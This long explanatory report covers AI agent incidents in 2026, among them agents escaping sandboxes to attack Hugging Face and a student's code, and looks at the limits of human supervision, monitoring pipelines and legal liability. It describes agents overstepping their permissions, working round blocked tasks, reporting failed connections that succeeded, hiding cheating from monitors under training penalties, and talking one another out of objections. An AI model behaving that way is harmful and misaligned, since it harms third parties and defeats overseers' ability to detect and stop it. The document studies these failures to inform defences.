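Many security specialists blamed the tests. Shortly after Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, compared it to the Hugging Face attack, which he had called "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The tests were poorly isolated. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and TechSpot quotes the company calling them a "failure of operational security". The tasks were often faulty too. AISI's had no apparent solution, which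 the institute thinks pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

But faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI also found runs in which an agent used a harmful method right away even though it had instructions for the intended one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Kumari reports that when Anthropic reran AISI's incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The test environment can't account for that difference, because it was the same for all four models.

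An agent's setup also matters a great deal. OpenAI gave its models ExploitGym tasks with the harness and instructions that Codex customers get. In early experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The models had not changed, so the difference came from the setup.

Each reading therefore identifies a real cause, and fixing either cause would have prevented much of the harm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Security failures are easier to understand and repair than alignment failures, but better sandboxes would not have stopped AISI's agent, which had permission to use the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents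 as agents become more capable.

The companies' main reply is that their customers get protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI ran Codex's automatic reviewer on a sample of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Both companies have since expanded their monitoring. These findings are encouraging, but they come from attacks the companies already knew about, and the agents had not been trying to get past these protections.

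Anthropic also says that its newer models behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still alarming for such a harmful action. The newer models caused harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real targets, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5 when a real target looks artificial.

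Critics reply that the companies did not find some of these cases themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. In the AISI incident, the bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the agent's two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, but the fourth, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months.

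*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) mainly criticises who investigates. OpenAI chose the investigators and only let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. Three people had six days on site to study more than a thousand very long records. They could not question the internal model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge these problems. They caught Sol making mistakes and say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, since they could check those against the raw data, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

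These criticisms don't show that there are many undiscovered incidents. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four. But its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, and other developers may not have looked as hard, so the known incidents are best treated as a minimum.

### What these tests can show about ordinary use

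Tests without safeguards show what a model may do when its other protections fail. Developers need to know this because filters miss things and people misconfigure software. These tests can also reveal behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Before July, Anthropic had never given Claude a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution.

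These tests can't show how often customers will see the same behaviour. AISI saw it in 10 of 122 runs, in which models with their filters off were working on an attack task with no apparent solution. ExploitGym added an unusually persistent model, time limits that sometimes ran to days, and thousands of agents that could leave messages in a shared place. Few customers will come across this combination. According to Engadget, AISI said there was no clear indication that the behaviour would occur outside tests.

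Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is partly convincing, because an agent already ordered to break into one computer needs only a small mistake to break into the wrong one. But OpenAI's first warnings came from routine tasks, not hacking exercises. The agent on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one on 12 May needed a file about proteins. Both were in training, without the protections that customers have, so these cases don't show that customers are at risk, only that an agent can start looking for a way round its restrictions when a dull task is blocked. Ordinary work is often blocked by dead links and missing files. In the incident described earlier, Claude was similarly blocked by a failed upload and tried to put an internal report on a public website, but an automatic check stopped it.

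Even a very effective safeguard may leave a noticeable number of failures when many people use agents. Suppose an agent without safeguards does something its user would have refused on one blocked task in 20, and safeguards reduce this to one in 2,000. If customers give agents a million blocked tasks a day, agents will still take 500 such actions daily. Most would probably be small, such as filling in a courier's form under the wrong name, and many users would never find out.

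Nobody has published the real figures. To estimate them, a developer could give agents thousands of everyday tasks with a missing file or an expired password, keep the normal safeguards on, and count how often the agents report the problem and how often they work around it. Anthropic has added a faulty task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, but that task is a hacking exercise too.

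## Can people supervise agents that work faster and longer than they do?

People can't review everything a busy agent does. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person spends 20 seconds on each, every hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to review. An eight-hour overnight run would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. If the agent waits for approval before each action, an hour's work takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, and someone has to stay at the screen throughout.

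Twenty seconds is also optimistic for the actions that matter. A supervisor can approve a command to list files at a glance, but has to know what a database table is for before approving its deletion. Supervisors therefore have to choose which actions to review and leave the rest to fixed limits and automatic checks.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in 1983. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also lose the skills they would need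 in an emergency. And if a computer decides faster and from more information than the operator can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. Greater reliability can even make supervision harder. If an agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions, a person who spends 20 seconds checking each action will take more than five hours, on average, to find one.

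People who get many requests also start to approve them out of habit. Hospitals had this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were unimportant. Claude Code's users may have formed the same habit, since they approved nearly every permission prompt but looked at Claude Code's plans more critically. Each needless prompt therefore wastes a few seconds and makes people less likely to look carefully at the next one.

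### Limits set before the agent starts

Ordinary software can enforce some limits without a person watching. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. The online shop's agent has to read orders, issue refunds and write to couriers, so its credential should not allow it to delete database tables. An attempt to delete one then fails, whether it results from a mistake, an instruction hidden in an email or a shortcut the agent has found.

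Least privilege doesn't stop an agent from doing harm with the access it has, such as refunding the wrong customer. Someone also has to work out in advance what access each task needs, and an agent with too little will get stuck on legitimate work. Temporary access helps, because a broad permission does less harm if it expires when the task ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced "standing privileges", permissions that are always in force, after the Hugging Face attack.

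A sandbox covers more kinds of mistake, since an agent can break anything inside it without touching real systems. But almost every useful sandbox has openings. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up the addresses behind website names. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should stop this, and now permits lookups only for a short list of domains. If each block failed one time in 100 and they had no weakness in common, both would fail together one time in 10,000.

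Isolation slows work. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and then had to decide separately whether each kind of work could safely resume. Results also have to leave the sandbox eventually, and isolation offers little protection if a programmer publishes an agent's code without reading it.

Spending limits cap money, computing, running time or the number of actions. The shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £50 without approval, but an agent stuck in a loop could issue 300 refunds of £50 in an hour, a total of £15,000. If the shop also set a cap of £500 a day, the agent would stop after ten. Caps don't prevent harm that uses little of what they count, such as deleting a database. A tight cap also stops some good work just before it is finished.

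Limits on how long agents run may deserve wider use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. The few staff who used it saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

### Checks while the agent works

Staged approval saves people's attention for steps that are consequential or hard to reverse. If an agent takes *a* actions an hour, a share *q* of them need approval, and each approval takes *s* minutes, the agent needs

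*a* × *q* × *s*

minutes of human attention an hour. With 300 actions, a 5% share and 20 seconds each, that is 5 minutes, so one person could in theory supervise 12 agents. But the remaining 15 actions are the difficult ones. At two minutes each they take half an hour, and the same person can supervise only two agents.

*The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) quotes Bainbridge's remark that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. This applies to supervising agents, since a programmer who has not seen the previous 200 actions may have no idea why the agent is trying to delete a table.

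Staged approval also misses harm that builds up from small steps. An agent might save a customer list to a file, move the file to another folder, and later publish everything in that folder. The request to publish would look routine to someone who didn't know what the folder contained. Staged approval also slows the agent down, since an agent that asks a question at 1 a.m. may have to wait until someone wakes up.

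A second model can review every action at any hour. OpenAI was already doing this with its internal coding agents in the spring. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a model had reviewed tens of millions of the agents' records and caught more than employees reported. But the reviewer can miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. Text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the reviewer.

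False alarms are the main practical difficulty. A hundred agents that each take 300 actions an hour produce 30,000 actions an hour. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about 300 false alarms an hour, far more than one person can investigate. A slower, more careful second reviewer could check those 300 and dismiss 99%, leaving three. But a person would then hear of a harmful action only if both reviewers flagged it, and if each catches 90% of the real problems it sees, the two together catch only 81%.

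Supervisors also need to be able to stop an agent, and this prevents harm only if the alert, the decision and the shutdown together take less time than the harm does. In the September escape, the alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Mediafax reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent taking 300 actions an hour would take about 750 in that time. OpenAI also found that its process had sometimes counted an agent's failure to find information as a sign that the agent had never got out, even though the agent's requests had reached outside services.

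Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the overnight coding agent stops halfway through upgrading a live website's payments library, customers may be unable to pay until someone finishes the upgrade or restores the old version.

### Logs, undo and incident reports

Logs let people find, sometimes much later, what they missed at the time. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian health services portal without authorisation and opened private files as well as public ones. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. The authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI is reviewing its logs as far back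 as January.

An agent with administrator access may be able to alter its own logs, so the logs are safer on a system it can't write to. Logs also hold private information, and they are far too long for people to read in full. Reading a random sample is more likely to catch a repeated problem than an isolated one. A company that reads a random 5% of its sessions has a 5% chance of finding a disaster that occurs in only one of them. If the same problem appears in 100 sessions, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

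Undo limits the damage from a mistake after someone finds it. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code for this reason, and a backup saved Lemkin's database after Replit's agent deleted it. But restoring yesterday's copy also erases today's genuine orders, and a backup can't undo the leak of an address to a stranger. Delaying an irreversible action can sometimes give people time to stop it. If the shop's mail server holds the agent's messages for ten minutes, an employee can cancel one before it goes out, and the only drawback is that customers wait ten minutes longer.

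Incident reports can keep one team from repeating another's mistake, but only if the right people read them. OpenAI's warnings from May never reached the leaders who dealt with the July outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI has also notified dozens of outside organisations whose systems its agents affected. Because such reports are embarrassing, companies have a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

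### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. In August, it began requiring them for all reinforcement learning and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, it requires them whenever the models use tools. By late October, the monitors also covered all internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to the news site Diario TI.

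NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how the system works, from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they pass goes to the next stage anyway, in case they have missed something.
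2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. If that model flags anything, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier records and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares those records with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person.

The most advanced training runs and internal Codex use skip the probes and go straight to the second stage. The comparison with network logs is especially valuable because the agent's account may be wrong. For example, the agent may report that a connection failed when it succeeded.

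Serious alerts now page security and research staff around the clock, typically within 15 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let a flagged run continue. Some critical alerts can also pause the work automatically, and OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic.

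If the alert takes fifteen minutes and the decision takes thirty, an agent working at 300 actions an hour can take 225 actions in the meantime. A 45-minute response is fast enough for an attack that develops over days, as July's did, but a deletion or a payment would be over long before then. Those actions need a limit or an approval step in advance.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing from training to safety.

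OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July records through it. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had studied this attack while improving its monitors. The September escape is better evidence because it was new and the alert took only 15 minutes, although the monitors underrated some other escapes by the same route. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test, also found previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

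Customers get a reduced version of this monitoring. OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own staff when customers use its most capable models. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. In a small shop with no security team, the owner would have to handle the alerts.

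### Penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Many of the agents in the July attack wrote openly that they were going out of bounds, so a monitor that read their reasoning could have caught them. But if developers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, they can teach it to cheat without saying so. On a task where honest failure scores 0 and a successful cheat scores 1, a one-point penalty for mentioning the cheat lowers the score of a cheat the model mentions to 0, while one it doesn't mention still scores 1.

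In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a second model found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so judging by its reasoning alone would have made the penalty seem much more effective than it was.

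In October 2026, OpenAI gave this behaviour as a reason for keeping its monitors separate from its rewards, according to NDTV Profit. When a monitor flags a training attempt, the company keeps the attempt in training and leaves its reward unchanged. This avoids teaching the model to hide from the monitor, but training can continue to reward a cheat the company has caught. To remove the incentive, OpenAI has to repair the task or its scoring. It is adding graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

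Even without such penalties, written reasoning may become less informative. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A company that relies on a model's written reasoning should keep checking it against what the model did.

### Whether agents can check one another

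Agents might supervise other agents when people lack the time, but one agent can also persuade another to drop an objection. During the July attack, one agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Agents that share a legitimate goal can also do worse together than one agent alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In the team, a manager agent divided each job into eight parts and gave each part to a coding agent.

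One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least

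(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to give up one goal, and teams gave up the one that protected patients more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 1 and 5 for two less capable models.

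On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So a developer can't tell how safe a team will be from how a single agent behaves, or from how a team behaves on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried ways to close the gap. They had separate reviewing agents, the other coders or the manager approve each coder's work. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and gave the team a group chat. None of these worked reliably. Teams did best when one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and able to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both measures, teams matched or came close to the single agent on nearly every model, though Opus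 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task.

The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program or to fix a problem they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, and the same explanation fitted the news task less well.

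Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and have no common goal. They built 77 scenarios in which several users share something scarce, and compared one agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each user. They tested up to five models in each setting, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, except for the last row, which gives a comparison that held across the models tested.

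| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could exchange messages | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for computing jobs | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | An extra agent to direct the others |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled successfully | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
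| Group meals and travel bookings | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Agents in larger groups were often less likely to act. In the computing scenarios, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this, but in the group bookings they made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs, so an agent that checks another by asking it questions may get false answers. A Claude model judged which actions lacked consent and which claims were false, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with human ones.

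The group bookings also had the simplest remedy, which was to have ordinary software block checkout until the agent placing the order had read its messages. Other agents had nearly always sent that agent the special request, but in a third to a half of the runs it checked out before the message entered its prompt. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any changes, only 47.4% succeeded with one agent in charge of checkout, and 73.1% succeeded with the software block.

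Both studies suggest that adding reviewers is less useful than giving one agent clear responsibility or having software enforce a necessary step. Neither study tested whether agents can catch another agent that deliberately hides what it is doing, which is harder. A shop can appoint a lead among its own agents, but it can't appoint one for the courier's agents.

### Work that people can still supervise

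People supervise best when they can check the result without retracing how the agent reached it. The coding agent that works overnight on a disposable copy of the website may take 2,400 actions, but a programmer might need only an hour to read the finished change and run the tests. The live site stays unchanged in the meantime, and the old version remains available afterwards. Mathematical proofs are even better suited to this if a program such as Lean can check them, because people then only have to confirm that the agent proved the right statement. The advantage shrinks as agents multiply, since ten agents that each submit an hour's reading every morning leave the programmer no time for other work.

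People can also manage small, repetitive actions if they cap the total. The shop can let its agent issue modest refunds, then check a sample each week and correct any mistakes. It can afford a few wrong refunds, and the sample should reveal any mistake the agent makes regularly.

Open-ended research is harder to supervise, since a bad decision on the first day can spoil a week's work without producing an error message. A person should review the plan early, when mistakes are easier to correct, instead of reading a polished report at the end. Mistakes are even harder to correct late when the agent works on live systems, or with strangers who may act on what it tells them. In those cases the owner can slow the agent down. If it takes 30 actions an hour, a person who spends 20 seconds on each can review an hour's actions in 10 minutes. The job then takes ten times as long. Few companies would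 accept that for routine programming, but a hospital might accept it for changes to its prescription system.

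## Who answers for what an agent does in other people's applications?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a refundable train ticket to London. The assistant misreads the fare conditions on the railway's website and pays £58 for a non-refundable ticket. While comparing trains, it also holds the last four seats on one train for twenty minutes. Another passenger who wanted one of those seats has to travel later and misses a job interview.

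| Party | What they controlled | Where they stand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the payment card | They asked for the right ticket and never saw the fare page |
| Operator, which built the assistant on another company's model | The instructions, tools and approval steps | It told the model to check fare conditions, but the model got them wrong |
| Model developer | The model's training | It did not choose the tools or see the request |
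| Website owner | The fare page and the rules for using the site | It sold what the buyer selected, perhaps without knowing that the buyer was software |
| Other passenger | Nothing | They don't know that an agent held the seats |

Contract law settles part of this. In the US, for example, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets software form a contract for its user even if no person has looked at the terms. A railway there could probably keep the money. The user could ask the operator to cover the loss, but the operator's terms may limit what it owes. Any claim by the operator against the developer would depend on a separate contract.

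The other passenger has no contract with the operator or the developer, so would have to prove that one of the companies was careless and that the missed interview was a foreseeable result. If both companies took reasonable care, the passenger may get nothing, despite having had no way to prevent the loss.

OpenAI was clearly the company to hold responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because it had developed the models, run the agents and set the task. In commercial products, different companies often fill those roles.

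### Air Canada and its chatbot

Responsibility is easier to assign when a company puts an automated system on its own website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's employees later said that the airline did not allow such applications.

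Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal did not accept that customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man* reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares.

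Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with automated tools that people programmed in advance. The decision may not concern AI as people now use the term, since McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

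More importantly, the case was about a statement. Moffatt bought the ticket relying on the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires reliance on false information. If an airline's AI agent cancelled a passenger's booking by mistake, the passenger would not have relied on any statement and would need a different claim, such as breach of contract. That claim would probably be stronger, because the airline would have failed to provide a flight it had sold.

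California has since written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault, so the law does not determine which company should pay.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

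Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent belongs to neither the customer nor the website. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account and order goods. Amazon does not want the Assistant to do this, even when the user does.

The dispute began before Comet existed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it objected in November 2024 to a feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies reached terms, but Amazon alleges that Perplexity broke this promise with Comet. Search Engine Journal reported that in October 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents. Amazon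 sued in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law.

Amazon argued that a website's owner decides who may enter. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful. Amazon also said that Comet created security risks and made shopping worse for customers. Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so customers can send software into any account they may enter themselves. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since agents "don't have eyeballs", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

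On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

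On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) identifies the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. They did not decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

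Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product, and the browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions about where to go next.
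4. The user's browser carries out the instructions.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges read the law as applying to a person who enters a computer system, and treated the Assistant as a tool. Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which Facebook successfully sued the company Power Ventures. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges considered that case different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

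The decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. It concerned a temporary order, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They left claims for breach of contract open and said that an agent that had more autonomy or communicated directly with a website's servers might lead to a different result.

The judges' reasoning could also leave some victims without a claim under the anti-hacking law, which requires intentional access. If an agent breaks into a system its user never mentioned, the user did not intend the break-in, and the agent, as a tool, does not count as a person who could. The victim would have to show that the company behind the agent accessed the system. The judges did not rule this out, but a law written for human hackers fits such a case poorly.

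Amazon then asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene again, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

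In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The difference between devices could matter a great deal if the mobile version sends requests to Amazon from Perplexity's servers. No court has yet made a final decision about either version.

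### A shop that can't tell who is shopping

On 20 September, Amazon also blocked Muse, an agent that Meta had released twelve days earlier. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the block followed a request to Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

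Amazon's notice to Muse users cited its Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta is not a party to them. Amazon could close the shopper's account, but that would punish a customer for using a product Meta designed. Meta's position under the anti-hacking law may be weaker than Perplexity's. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If Meta hosts that machine, Muse's requests reach Amazon from Meta's equipment, not the user's.

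Amazon argues that agents should need a website's agreement to shop there. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), it says food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally work this way. But Amazon's own agent for buying from other shops, Buy for Me, lets brands opt out, which is weaker protection than Amazon wants for itself. Amazon also sells advertising and has its own shopping agents, so its security concerns may be genuine but not its only reason for blocking Meta's agent.

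### Identifiers, credentials and records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to identify and trace.

An agent identifier works somewhat like a car's number plate. The agent attaches the identifier to its requests, and a website can use it to look up which company operates the agent and perhaps which model it runs on. Since anyone can copy a plain label, the operator should also sign each request with a secret key, so that the website can check the signature with the matching public key. The railway could then see that one agent was holding four seats and limit it to one. The passenger who missed the interview could at least learn from the railway which operator to complain to. But the identifier wouldn't show whether the mistake came from the user, the operator's instructions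 or the model.

A delegated credential records what the user allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending the access tokens that websites already use so that they identify the user, the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. An ordinary token would cover any ticket, but this one could cover only a single refundable ticket to London this week, so the railway's software would reject the £58 fare before taking payment. If it accepted the fare anyway, the user would have good evidence that the sale exceeded what they had authorised. This works well for conditions that software can check, such as a price or a date, but badly for a request like "find me something comfortable".

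The activity records that help an owner supervise an agent can also help an outsider prove a claim. In the ticket example, they could show that the page included the word "non-refundable" and that the model read it and paid anyway. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone whose agent does the shopping may never see the page that misled it. The operator usually holds the records and has little reason to volunteer those that show its own mistakes, so a victim needs a legal right to obtain them.

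None of these measures catches an agent whose operator wants to hide. Even honest operators have a reason not to identify their agents, because identified agents are easier to block. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September, Amazon was asking 99 named agents to stay out of its entire site through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Muse had no name that Amazon could add to the file. If websites may refuse any agent that identifies itself, rules that require identification will also give large websites more control over which assistants people can use.

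A permanent identifier also raises a serious privacy objection, because it would let websites recognise a person's agent wherever it went, even if the person never gave a name. Records of an agent's work may reveal even more, since they can include medical appointments, bank balances and private messages.

In a lawsuit filed on 27 November, two Californians allege that after they had switched off access to their browsing history, Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, along with identifiers that could link the visits. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) stresses that no court has ruled on these claims and that the complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data to build profiles.

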